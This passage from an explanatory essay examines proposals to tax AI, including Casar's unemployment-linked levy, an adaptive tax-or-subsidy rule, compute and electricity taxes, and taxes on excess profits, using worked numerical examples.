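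### The Casar bill

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) would tax companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, sell access to them or modify them. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, each company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount:

token amount = token rate × market value of the tokens it processes

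transaction amount = transaction rate × (AI revenue + certain dealings with related companies)

The token rate is 2 percent and the transaction rate 3 percent as long as U-4 unemployment is 5 percent or less. U-4 is a government measure that counts the officially unemployed plus people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they won't find one. It is usually a few tenths of a percentage point above the official rate. The Tax Foundation has cited an official rate of 4.4 percent, which would put U-4 at about 4.7 percent, so the lowest tax rates would apply.

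In a New York Times interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar says the double calculation stops companies from redefining the token to pay less. The token amount already gives some protection because it depends on the tokens' value, not their number. The double calculation matters more for companies that give AI away. A company that sells all its tokens at market value owes the transaction amount, 3 percent of its revenue, because the token amount is only 2 percent. If a company earns $100 million but also runs a free chatbot, and its tokens are worth $200 million in total, the transaction amount is $3 million and the token amount is $4 million, so it owes the larger amount, $4 million.

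The tax would apply differently to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company that deploys such a model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A company that replaced its call-center staff with an open-weight model would therefore have a strong reason to describe the change as a service improvement.

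Above 5 percent unemployment, the bill raises both rates by formula. An invented schedule, simpler than a real one needs to be, shows how such a link works. Each extra point of U-4 adds one point to both rates:

| U-4 unemployment | Token rate | Transaction rate | Tax on $100 billion of AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 2% | 3% | $3 billion |
| 6% | 3% | 4% | $4 billion |
| 8% | 5% | 6% | $6 billion |
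| 10% | 7% | 8% | $8 billion |

The last column assumes that every company owes the transaction amount and that sales don't change.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department, which would award grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week), with health coverage like that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person, not a machine, would have to do the main duties. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year.

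Such a program would be small compared with mass unemployment. If each job costs $70,000 a year, $8 billion pays for about 114,000 jobs. But a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent would put roughly 8.5 million more Americans out of work. Hiring them all would cost almost $600 billion a year, and an 8 percent tax would raise that much only if AI sales reached about $7.4 trillion. Sales could reach that level if AI did much of the country's work, but unemployment could rise sharply long before then.

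### A tax that could become a subsidy

Jonathan Choi of Washington University and Paul Connell of Wisconsin would let the rate fall below zero. Their 2026 proposal, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, starts from the fact that even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether AI will replace workers or make them more useful. Choi and Connell extend a standard economic model of automation and compare policies in two scenarios, one where AI mostly substitutes for workers and one where it mostly complements them.

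They find that a fixed tax designed for either world causes large losses in the other. They instead propose an adaptive rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidizes it when wages rise. Of the policies they compare, only this rule improves welfare in both worlds.

A much simpler model than theirs shows why a fixed rate fails. Suppose the best rate is b and the harm from choosing a different rate t grows with the square of the error. Compared with having no tax, the gain is then

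gain = b² − (t − b)² = t × (2b − t)

If b is +10 percent when AI replaces workers and −10 percent when it complements them, the gains in arbitrary units are:

| Policy | AI replaces workers | AI complements workers |
|---|---|---|
| No tax or subsidy | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed 10% tax | +100 | −300 |
| Fixed 10% subsidy | −300 | +100 |
| Adaptive rate that reaches 6% in the right direction | +84 | +84 |
| Adaptive rate that overshoots to 25% | −125 | −125 |

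A rate produces a gain only if it has the same sign as the best rate and is less than twice its size. No fixed rate can have the right sign in both worlds. An adaptive rate can, but policymakers have to identify which world they are in and avoid overshooting, and both are hard in practice.

Choi and Connell would first remove the tax code's preference for machines over workers, then add a national sales tax on AI use. An independent labor-market body would index the tax rate to unemployment caused by AI or to changes in real wages. This resembles how a central bank works more than Casar's formula does, because someone has to judge how AI has affected the labor market.

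Paying people to use AI would also create an opportunity for fraud that a positive tax doesn't. At a rate of −5 percent, two companies that each bought $1 million of pointless AI services from the other would collect $100,000 between them. Governments deal with similar schemes in value-added tax, so the problem is manageable.

Other economic models suggest that the rate should change over time. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), redistribution can keep the pay of workers whom AI can replace at its starting level, while other workers receive the whole net gain. For instance, AI might cut the replaceable workers' total pay from $50 to $45 and raise other workers' total pay from $50 to $65. Transferring $5 to the first group restores its pay and leaves the second with $60. If AI then improves and the totals before the transfer become $40 and $80, the transfer has to double to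 $10.

The rate might also need to fall eventually. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Guerreiro and co-authors in which the best tax on robots declines to zero as displaced workers retire and younger ones choose occupations knowing what robots can do.

### Two rates that already adjust

The best-known formula for interest rates is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993:

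policy rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the terms are percentages. The output gap is how far the economy's output is above or below what it can sustain. With inflation at 2 percent and no gap, the rule gives a policy rate of 4 percent. In a recession with inflation at 1 percent and output 4 percent below its sustainable level, it gives 0.5 percent.

A levy tied to unemployment would make AI more expensive in a recession, whereas the Taylor rule makes borrowing cheaper. Under the invented schedule, a recession that raised U-4 from 5 to 10 percent would raise the transaction rate from 3 to 8 percent. The jobs program would offset this by spending the revenue at once, so Casar's bill might support total spending even as it raised firms' costs. If AI companies would otherwise have saved much of that money, the overall effect could be a small stimulus.

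Central banks treat the Taylor rule as a guide. The Fed compares its decisions with several such rules but can ignore them all, for example when it thinks an oil shock will soon pass. Casar's formula would be binding, though the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

In Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, the model is a different one, the fee behind the Universal Service Fund. The fund subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the fee that phone companies pay. Simplified, the calculation is

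fee rate = money the programs need ÷ phone companies' interstate and international revenue

Casar wants a tax on AI to fund as many jobs as AI eliminates, with the rate adjusted to meet that goal. Hiring 500,000 people at $70,000 each would cost $35 billion, so a tax on $100 billion in AI sales would need a rate of 35 percent. If the tax reduced sales by a fifth, the rate would have to rise to 44 percent to raise the same $35 billion, which would reduce sales again.

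Something similar has happened to the phone fee, which rose from below 6 percent in 2000 to above 36 percent in 2025, mainly because the phone revenue it is charged on shrank. AI sales are growing, so a levy could avoid this for a long time. But a rate set to meet a spending target rises fastest when its tax base is weakest. The bill's link to unemployment is safer in this respect, because a fall in AI sales wouldn't automatically raise the rate.

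| | What the rate depends on | Who changes it | Effect of an ordinary recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar bill | U-4 unemployment | Formula in the law | Tax rises |
| Choi and Connell's tax | AI-caused unemployment or real wages | Independent body | No change, if the body measures correctly |
| Taylor rule | Inflation and output | Central bank, at its discretion | Interest rate falls |
| Universal Service Fund fee | Program costs and phone revenue | FCC, every quarter | Fee rises if revenue falls |

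### Which unemployment did AI cause?

U-4 does not measure why people are out of work. It stayed above 5 percent for about eight years after the 2008 financial crisis and reached about 15 percent in April 2020, during the pandemic. A formula like the invented one would have raised taxes on AI throughout the first period and to about 13 percent in the second, though AI caused neither rise in unemployment.

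American states fund unemployment benefits with a payroll tax on employers, and many raise it after a recession to refill their funds. Employers then pay more per worker just as they might start hiring again. A tax on AI that rose with unemployment would not fall directly on payrolls, but it would still raise business costs at a bad time, including for firms whose AI helps their employees.

Tying the tax rate only to unemployment caused by AI would avoid raising it in an ordinary recession, but nobody has a reliable measure of that unemployment. The obvious method is to compare unemployment in occupations that AI can do with unemployment in those it can't. Suppose unemployment rises from 3 to 6 percent among office workers whose tasks AI can do, and from 5 to 6 percent among everyone else. The first group's increase is 2 points larger, so if that group makes up 30 percent of the labor force,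 AI would appear to account for 0.6 points of national unemployment.

This estimate could easily be too high or too low. Programmers and marketing staff also lose jobs when high interest rates hit technology companies, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. And if displaced office workers compete for jobs as drivers or shop assistants, unemployment rises in the comparison group too, which hides part of AI's effect. The Tax Foundation sees only weak evidence that AI is the main reason for slow hiring of entry-level office workers. It also cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that found changes in the labor force similar to those that accompanied personal computers. A body setting the rate on that evidence would probably have chosen zero, but it might have had to revise the estimate a year later.

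Better data on AI's effects on work would help. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study these effects, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes two bills on layoffs. One would require large employers and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs. The other, which is bipartisan, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor.

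The section-by-section summary in the Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) describes another approach, in which participating organizations regularly submit combined workforce data with personal details removed. The Labor Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up a process with the Census Bureau.

Employers might report AI layoffs less honestly once a tax depended on their reports. A single company would have little reason to lie, because 1,000 layoffs change national unemployment by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But the AI industry would gain a great deal from a narrow definition of an AI layoff, and would lobby the agency that writes the definition.

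Real wages are easier to measure than AI-caused unemployment, but they can move the wrong way. In April 2020, average real hourly pay in the United States rose more than 5 percent in a month because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. A rule based on that figure would have subsidized automation during the worst month of job losses on record. Average pay can also fall when firms hire, as it did at American factories where bonus depreciation brought in younger workers. Tracking the same people's pay over time could avoid some of these errors, but it would miss people who had lost their jobs.

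*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests another possible trigger: in the paper's model, the government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work instead. An accountant who retrains as an electrician may never appear in the unemployment figures, so career changes could reveal displacement that U-4 misses. But people also change careers for better pay or because they dislike offices, so the body would again have to work out why people were switching.

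The cause of unemployment matters much less when unemployment triggers spending than when it sets a tax rate. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Senator Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would allow benefits to last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26. Someone who has been out of work for eight months needs the money whether they lost the job to AI or to a recession. U-4 is therefore a reasonable trigger for expanding a jobs program, even though it is a poor basis for deciding how heavily to tax AI.

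### Reacting too late

Even a perfect measure would leave the problem of delay. Let x be the gap, in percentage points, between unemployment and the level lawmakers want. A simple model of a levy that responds to this gap is

x′(t) = −k × x(t − L)

Here x′(t) is how fast the gap changes, L is the delay in years between a gap and the levy's effect on jobs, and k is the strength of the response. If k is 0.5 and the gap was 2 points L years ago, unemployment is now falling by 1 point a year, even if the gap has since closed.

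Substituting x = e^(λt) into the equation gives λ = −k × e^(−λL). This has a real solution only if kL is at most 1/e (about 0.37), in which case the gap can shrink smoothly to zero. With a larger kL, unemployment overshoots the target and swings around it. The swings die out if kL is below π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is above. When kL equals π/2, one complete swing takes four times as long as the delay L.

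If the delay is two years, which is plausible for a policy that works through hiring, the gap closes without swings only if k is below about 0.18. At higher values the gap swings, and the swings die out only if k is below about 0.79. The table starts with a gap that has been steady at 2 points, and year 0 is when the levy first affects jobs.

| Strength of response | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
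|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.15 (kL = 0.3) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| k = 0.5 (kL = 1) | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| k = 1 (kL = 2) | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 |

With the strongest response, the gap between unemployment and its target closes after one year. But the tax's effects lag, so they still reflect the earlier gap and push unemployment well below the target. The rule then cuts the tax or turns it into a subsidy, which keeps encouraging automation long after unemployment has started to rise again. By year 6, the gap is larger than it was at the start.

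The gentle response avoids swings but may be too slow to keep up with AI. If AI keeps adding g points to unemployment every year, unemployment settles g ÷ k points above the target instead of returning to it. If g is half a point and k is the highest value that avoids swings, unemployment stays about 2.7 points above the target for as long as AI keeps displacing people at that pace.

Lawmakers could smooth noisy unemployment figures by using a 12-month average, but that adds about six months of delay, which reduces the highest k that avoids swings to 0.15, from 0.18. They could also limit how much the tax rate changes each year, or respond to earlier signals such as job advertisements. The Fed also responds to unemployment, so the two policies could overshoot together even if each is moderate.

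A mild schedule is unlikely to cause such swings, because it would barely affect hiring. In the most favorable case in the earlier labor-demand example, AI makes up 5 percent of firms' costs and people can easily take over its work. Raising the tax from 3 to 8 percent would then increase employment by about 0.17 percent, which would do little to offset a 5-point rise in unemployment. Closing that gap by making AI more expensive would take a rate far above 100 percent, and a tax that high could overshoot. Most of the jobs under Casar's bill would have to come from how the government used the revenue.

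### Who may set the rate?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, but Congress can let someone else calculate or adjust a rate if it provides enough guidance. In 1928, the Supreme Court allowed the president to adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" to follow. In June 2025, it upheld the Universal Service Fund fee by six votes to three, finding that the law's description of the fund's purposes gave the Federal Communications Commission enough direction. The majority rejected the challengers' argument that a law letting an agency raise revenue needs a fixed limit on the rate or the amount.

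Casar's approach is legally simpler. Congress would set the formula, and the tax authority would insert a published number, much as it does when it adjusts income-tax brackets for inflation. Choi and Connell's independent body would have more discretion. A law directing the body to measure AI-caused unemployment and apply a set schedule would probably be legally safer than one directing it to choose whatever rate is best for workers. Congress would also have to authorize payments in advance for any period when the rate was negative, because the government can't spend money without congressional approval.

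Britain's finance ministry has had a similar power for decades. In 1961, Parliament let the Treasury raise or lower a group of indirect taxes by up to a tenth between budgets to steer the economy. A later version lets it temporarily change the rate of value-added tax by up to a quarter. The government used this power in December 2008, during the financial crisis, to cut the tax from 17.5 to 15 percent. An AI tax could have similar limits, such as a range from −5 to 10 percent, which would also reduce the risk of overshooting.

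Elected ministers make these British decisions, though, while Choi and Connell want an independent body to set the tax rate. The usual argument for an independent central bank is that politicians like low interest rates before elections even if inflation follows. AI companies and unions would both put pressure on whoever set an AI tax, which is a reason to make that decision independent of both. But the democratic objection is stronger than it is for interest rates, because the body would directly decide how much money the government takes from one industry.

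A formula doesn't remove political pressure either. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. If billions of dollars in tax depended on the bureau's unemployment figure, a president would have one more reason to want an ally running it. The Treasury's emergency power in Casar's bill is another weak point. Mass unemployment might count as a national emergency, so an administration that disliked the tax could try to suspend it just when the formula had raised the rate.

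### What proponents reply

Despite the uncertainty about how AI will affect jobs, Casar would rather have a system in place for a job crisis that never comes than face one unprepared. Because taxes take a long time to pass, this is the best argument for an automatic rate, though the bill's tax would not apply until a year after enactment.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. But revenue also depends on AI sales. If AI made workers far more productive without mass job losses, and companies spent $500 billion a year on it, the 3 percent base rate would still raise $15 billion a year. In that case, Choi and Connell's tax would become a subsidy.

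Casar answers the objection that a tax would slow the adoption of AI by saying that this is partly the aim, because delayed layoffs give workers time to adapt. He also argues that a tax on AI use would raise money even if employers dismissed people before AI companies made a profit, whereas a corporate income tax would not. This is a real advantage if layoffs come early. Workers would gain little time, though. If token prices halve every year, raising the transaction rate from 3 to 8 percent would postpone automation by about 25 days, even if sellers passed on the whole increase.

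Choi and Connell argue that people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up should both accept an adaptive rule in advance, since each side expects the evidence to prove it right. So far there is little sign of such an agreement. Casar's bill had only Democratic cosponsors in August, and Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC says he is "not hearing anything" from Republicans about taxing AI (Leddy, *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*). Someone confident that AI will create jobs might still prefer no tax to one whose rate depends on a government body agreeing with them.

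## Is compute the right thing to tax, and in what form?

Taxing computing power is a reasonable way to charge data centers for pollution or strain on the grid, but a poor way to share the gains from AI. A tax on unusually high profits would share those gains better, although it would raise little from AI companies until they make money. The case for taxing computing power to protect workers depends on how well the government can help them in other ways.

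### Why economists object to taxing inputs

The main objection to a compute levy comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people buy and earn, but not what businesses buy to produce something else. This principle, which economists call production efficiency, means that taxes shouldn't lead firms to produce things more wastefully.

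In a simple example, a data center produces computing power, and an insurer uses it to settle claims for households. The insurer can settle a batch of claims with $100 of computing power or $104 of clerks' time.

| | No tax | 10% tax on compute | 4% tax on settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's cost with AI | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| Insurer's cost with clerks | $104 | $104 | $104 |
| Method the insurer chooses | AI | Clerks | AI |
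| Households pay | $100 | $104 | $104 |
| Government collects | $0 | $0 | $4 |

Households pay $104 under either tax. With a tax on claims, the extra $4 goes to the government, which can spend it on the clerks, whereas with a tax on compute it pays for a more expensive way of doing the same work. The example assumes that the clerks could find other jobs at the same pay, and much of the disagreement is about whether they could.

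Brian Albrecht applies this reasoning to compute in Economic Forces. Medical imaging, logistics and customer service all use computing power, so taxing it would raise costs in each and shrink the economy before the government redistributed anything. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The objection doesn't apply to a tax on a household's chatbot subscription, because the household isn't using the chatbot to produce something for sale.

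Chips and data centers are capital, so Albrecht also cites a result by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd against taxing capital in the long run. That result is less secure, because Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that it fails in some versions of the models Chamley and Judd used.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI might weaken the case against taxing capital further (a New York Times column excerpted on TaxProf Blog covers the debate). Albrecht replies that taxing mobile capital lowers wages. His argument applies better to AI that makes workers more productive than to AI that replaces them.

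The production-efficiency argument also wrongly assumes that the rest of the tax system treats compute neutrally. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) points out that US tax law subsidizes corporate borrowing for AI data centers. If a company buys a $40,000 chip with borrowed money at 6 percent interest, deducting the interest lowers what the chip must earn in its first year by about $500. A 1-cent electricity tax raises that amount by $175, offsetting about a third of the subsidy. Limiting the interest deduction would target the subsidy more precisely, because an electricity tax also applies to companies that don't borrow.

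Pollution is another reason to depart from neutrality, but it justifies a tax on pollution rather than on compute. Compute may also have benefits its buyers don't pay for. Albrecht suggests that chipmakers learn from each other's experience and that AI leads to inventions in other industries, in which case the best policy could be a subsidy. He doubts that anyone could measure these benefits well enough to set the rate.

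### When the objection fails

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed a government with far more precise tools than any real one has. It can set a separate tax rate for every product and every kind of work, and pure profits either don't exist or go entirely to the government. They also assumed that markets work well. Several economists have asked what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume that the government can see what people earn but not whether their jobs are routine, so it can't tax each kind of work separately. As robots get cheaper, routine workers' pay falls relative to that of other workers. The government could help routine workers by taxing high earners more, but high earners would then work less. A robot tax narrows the pay gap directly, so the government needs to redistribute less through the income tax. In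 the model, this benefit justifies some lost production, but only until the older routine workers, who can't change occupation, have retired.

Costinot and Werning make a similar change in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), where everyone faces the same income-tax schedule. They use evidence on how robots affected pay at different income levels to calculate that the best tax on robots is between about 1 and 4 percent. They also show that the tax may need to fall as automation deepens, even if inequality keeps growing. Casar's starting rates of 2 and 3 percent are within their range, but this is partly luck, because industrial robots and AI affect different workers.

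Both arguments depend on who loses from the technology. Industrial robots mostly reduced the pay of people who already earned less than average. If AI mainly replaces call-center staff, the same reasoning supports a tax. If it mainly replaces programmers and financial analysts, a tax would protect people with above-average pay, and the reasoning could even support a subsidy. A tax on all computing power would apply to both uses of AI alike.

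In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) drop a different assumption, that people can borrow to get through a bad period. Suppose automation cuts a household's pay by $20,000 this year and raises it by $23,000 two years from now. At 5 percent interest, the later gain is worth about $20,900 today, so a household that could borrow would come out ahead. One that can't borrow might miss rent payments and would much prefer the change to come later. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate.

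In their model, the government should therefore slow automation while displaced workers are moving to new jobs, even if it doesn't care about inequality. Unemployment benefits reduce the problem but don't remove it. This is the best theoretical case for a temporary levy, but the levy would have to be large. If token prices halve every year, a tax would have to double the price of AI to delay automation by one year.

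The case for slowing automation also depends on how workers fare afterwards. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that can't insure themselves against losing skilled work. When automation makes retraining harder and a few people own most of the gains, the economy ends up with less consumption and less capital than it would have without automation. When productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader, it ends up with more of both. A rough comparison with US data puts today's economy near the boundary between the two cases. Bayraktar chose many of the key assumptions to create these scenarios and compares only long-run outcomes, so a government can't use the model to decide how fast automation should go.

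Korinek and Lockwood question the assumption that people eventually consume most of what the economy produces, which nobody had much reason to doubt in 1971. For now, they accept the objection to taxing inputs, so they would exempt AI that businesses use. But they consider a later stage in which AI systems run companies on their own and reinvest nearly everything in more data centers and power plants. A tax on wages or human consumption would then miss much of the economy, and the government might have to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

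The working paper behind their article, *Public finance in the age of AI*, treats this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock. Suppose autonomous AI companies own $1 trillion of resources that grow by 20 percent a year. A government that takes all the growth collects $200 billion a year from the start. If it waits five years, the resources grow to about $2.5 trillion and it can collect about $500 billion a year. How long to wait depends on how patient people are. No such companies exist yet, so this argument gives little support for a compute tax today.

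### Revenue or restraint?

A levy that sharply reduces AI use leaves the government with less to tax. Suppose AI sales are $100 billion before a tax and sellers pass the whole tax on to customers. If the elasticity of demand stays the same at every price,

revenue = tax rate × $100 billion × (1 + tax rate)^(−e)

where e is the elasticity written as a positive number.

| Tax rate | Fall in AI use, e = 0.5 | Revenue, e = 0.5 | Fall in AI use, e = 3 | Revenue, e = 3 |
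|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | $18 billion | 42% | $12 billion |
| 50% | 18% | $41 billion | 70% | $15 billion |
| 100% | 29% | $71 billion | 88% | $13 billion |

When customers respond strongly to price, doubling the rate from 50 to 100 percent reduces revenue, because the tax base shrinks by more than half. Revenue peaks at a rate of 1 ÷ (e − 1), where e measures how strongly customers respond. If e is 3, that rate is 50 percent. If e is 1 or less, revenue keeps rising with the rate.

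Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, a research organization in Washington, are right that slowing AI and raising money conflict when a government chooses which of two things to tax at the same rate, since the one people can avoid more easily raises less. The two aims conflict less when the government is deciding how high to set the rate. In the table, raising the rate from 20 to 50 percent reduces AI use and increases revenue, even when e is 3. The government has to choose between the two aims only above 50 percent.

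Demand for AI probably falls by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, at least in the first year or so. A national levy on all AI use would therefore be better at raising money than at slowing AI. A levy in a single state could easily reduce computing there and raise little money, because companies can move their computing to another state without using less of it overall.

The conflict matters most when a program depends on the tax revenue. If Congress expected a 20 percent tax to pay for $18 billion of jobs a year and customers turned out to be very responsive to price, the program would be $6 billion short. Albrecht adds that the harm a tax does grows roughly with the square of its rate. With an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent tax on $100 billion of sales wastes about $0.5 billion of value, and a 20 percent tax wastes about $2 billion.

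Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, tests whether an AI tax would destroy its own tax base. The simulation follows 2,000 households in a country that, like Britain, buys its AI from foreign companies. The owners of AI charge a markup worth about 13 percent of the country's output. A tax on AI revenue goes from zero to 40 percent, and the owners offer less AI as their after-tax profit falls.

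Revenue keeps rising with the tax rate, though it is 5 to 25 percent lower than it would be if the owners didn't respond. But revenue alone is a poor test of whether the tax is worthwhile. A 10 percent levy collects 3.7 percent of output, so a 40 percent levy would collect less than 15 percent, while output would fall about 22 percent below its level without the tax. Wossnig also limits how much damage the tax can do in each period, so the simulation can't rule out that revenue would start to fall at some rate.

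A government that mainly wants to slow AI could also use permits or limits on construction, which are more predictable than a tax. Faivre and Cen mention that American legislators might still choose a tax because it could be easier to pass. The Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

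### Eight things to tax

Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes without recommending one, and Faivre and Cen suggest starting with the aim of the tax and then looking for something measurable that matches it. The table compares the eight main candidates.

| What to tax | What the tax discourages | How to measure it | How companies could avoid it | Aim it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All data-center computing, AI or not | Meters | Move to another state or country | Covering pollution costs |
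| Reserved capacity | Booking grid capacity that goes unused | Utility contracts | Reserve too little, or generate power on site | Covering grid costs |
| Chips | Building data centers | Invoices and customs records | Buy early, or rent chips abroad | Slowing construction |
| Training computation | Developing large models | Company logs of chip use | Train abroad, or stay just below a threshold | Restraining or funding oversight of large models |
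| Data-center receipts | Renting out computing power | Sales accounts | Use their own data centers, or undercharge related companies | Raising revenue |
| Tokens | Using AI models | Token counts or customers' bills | Run models on their own machines, or buy from untaxed foreign sellers | Slowing AI use |
| AI revenue | Selling AI services | Sales accounts | Bundle AI with other products, or book sales abroad | Raising revenue |
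| Excess profits | Little, if the government shares losses | Company accounts and an estimate of normal profit | Shift profits to other countries or other parts of the business | Sharing the gains |

Electricity is the easiest of these to measure, but a tax on data-center emissions, also on Ramzanali's list, would do more to reward cleaner power. Companies can pay less electricity tax by using more efficient chips, which helps if the aim is to reduce pollution but not if it is to raise steady revenue.

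A tax on reserved capacity gives data centers a reason not to reserve more power than they need. Utilities build power lines and plants for the demand that data centers predict, and other customers may have to pay if the demand doesn't arrive. Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60. An electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour costs it about $5.3 million a year, and reserving less doesn't lower the tax. A yearly tax of $87,600 per reserved megawatt, which is what the electricity tax would charge for a megawatt used all year, costs $8.8 million, and cutting the reservation to 70 megawatts saves $2.6 million. Minimum charges like those in Ohio and Virginia have much the same effect, so a state that already has them gains less from this tax.

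Training computation is hard to tax well. Gordon and Patel note that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training could discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs. For example, a hospital might use a general model as it is instead of training it further on medical records. Taxing only training runs above a compute threshold would exempt the hospital, but developers could design their runs to stay below it.

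A token tax would not cover training. A tax on rented computing power would cover both training and use, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centers. To prevent this, Faivre and Cen would also tax internal use, charging per unit because internal use has no price. An hour on an old chip would then be taxed the same as an hour on the newest one, unless the law set a different rate for each.

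Legislators also have to define AI if they want to tax only AI. Albrecht argues that companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover video games and phone autocorrect. Faivre and Cen suggest that the government could tax all of a company's data-center activity if the company advertises an AI product. This would discourage exaggerated claims about AI, but a company could escape the tax by calling its product "smart software". Taxing all data-center electricity would not require a definition of AI.

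### Taxing excess profits instead

A well-designed tax on excess profits would take some of the gains from AI without making any worthwhile investment unprofitable. Excess profit, which economists call rent, is whatever a company earns above the return that investors need. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion and investors need 8 percent, or $80 million a year. If it earns $200 million a year, the excess is $120 million, and a 30 percent tax on that takes $36 million. Investors keep $164 million, so they would still build it. A data center that earns exactly $80 million owes nothing.

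Risk makes this harder. Suppose another project has an equal chance of earning $200 million and losing $40 million. Its average profit is $80 million, just enough to attract investors. The tax takes $36 million if the project succeeds and refunds nothing if it fails. That lowers the average to $62 million, so investors drop the project. The government can avoid this by paying the company 30 percent of any shortfall below $80 million. The company would then receive $36 million after a loss, which would return the average to $80 million. Letting companies carry losses forward with interest would also work, provided they survived long enough to use them.

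Sharing losses matters for AI because many companies have lost money for years in the hope of large profits later. Ramzanali says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on their excess profits would raise nothing for now. If it shared losses through immediate payments, the government could owe them billions of dollars.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, and Ramzanali reports that they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. To tax their AI profits, the government would have to separate those profits from what the companies earn on advertising, office software or retail. Faivre and Cen suggest requiring companies to report AI profits separately or to put their AI business in its own subsidiary. A company could then reduce the subsidiary's profit by charging it high rent for data centers that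 another part of the company owned.

Taxing all corporate profits avoids having to separate out AI. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a corporate income tax can reach excess profits if companies can deduct enough to exempt normal returns. US law comes close for chips because it lets companies deduct the full price at once. If Congress raised the corporate rate from 21 to 28 percent and kept that write-off, a $40,000 chip bought with a company's own money would still have to earn $13,200 in its first year to be worth buying, because the deduction would save the company more tax, offsetting the higher tax on the chip's earnings. Only chips that earned more than investors needed would add to tax revenue.

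The write-off is therefore useful, but Warner's and Wyden's plans would both remove it for AI data centers. Letting companies deduct interest as well goes too far, because it subsidizes chips they buy with loans. A government that wanted to tax excess profits could keep the write-off, end the interest deduction for new investments and raise the corporate rate.

Gordon and Patel favor broader taxes on income from capital, including capital gains, because these would raise more than any tax on AI alone. They describe a working paper in which AI improves the federal budget. Even with those gains, federal debt in 2056 would be well above today's 101 percent of gross domestic product. If the government taxed the extra capital income at ordinary rates, debt would fall below that share.

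Another way to tax companies before they make a profit is to collect shares instead of money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would give the public half the shares of leading AI companies, held in a fund modeled on Alaska's oil fund, according to the column on TaxProf Blog. The fund's value would rise if AI became very profitable and fall if it didn't. A one-time tax on existing companies wouldn't make their next data center more expensive, but investors might doubt that it would happen only once and so demand a higher return from any new company that could become a target.

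Large profits from AI may never arrive. In one of Wossnig's simulations, open models and new competitors push prices down until the markup disappears. Customers benefit, but the government has nothing left to tax. The fall in token prices during 2026 suggests something like this could happen to model companies, while chipmakers and data-center owners keep larger profits as long as their products are scarce.

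### Exports, imports and double taxation

A tax on AI can depend on where the computer is or where the customer is, and the choice determines whether the tax puts domestic companies at a disadvantage. The table shows a 10 percent US tax on $100 of AI services.

| Sale | US tax based on the computer's location | US tax based on the customer's location |
|---|---|---|
| US data center to US customer | $10 | $10 |
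| US data center to German customer | $10 | $0 |
| German data center to US customer | $0 | $10 |

A tax based on where the computing happens makes American exports more expensive and favors imports. A tax based on where the customer is avoids both effects, as value-added taxes do by exempting exports and charging imports. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to relocate than computing, which is a reason to tax according to the customer's location.

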